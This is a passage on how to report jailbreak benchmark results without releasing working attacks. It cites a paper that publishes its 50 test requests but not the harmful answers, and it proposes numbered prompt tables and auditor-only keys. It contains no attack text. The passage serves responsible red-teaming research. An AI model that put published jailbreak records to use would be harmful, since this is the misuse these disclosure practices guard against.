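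Publishing everything can also be dangerous, because a complete record of successful attacks on a chatbot is a collection of working jailbreaks. Even a list of the plain requests the chatbot answers could help someone looking for weapons instructions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends keeping what an auditor would need and handling sensitive outputs with care. The paper prints its 50 requests but not the harmful answers.

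A table of successes and failures with numbered prompts is enough for a paired test, and it needn't include any attack text. If several papers use the same public prompts and numbering, readers can compare results across them. For the most dangerous requests, a tester could use random labels and give the key only to auditors. Readers could then still compare defences within the paper, but not across papers.
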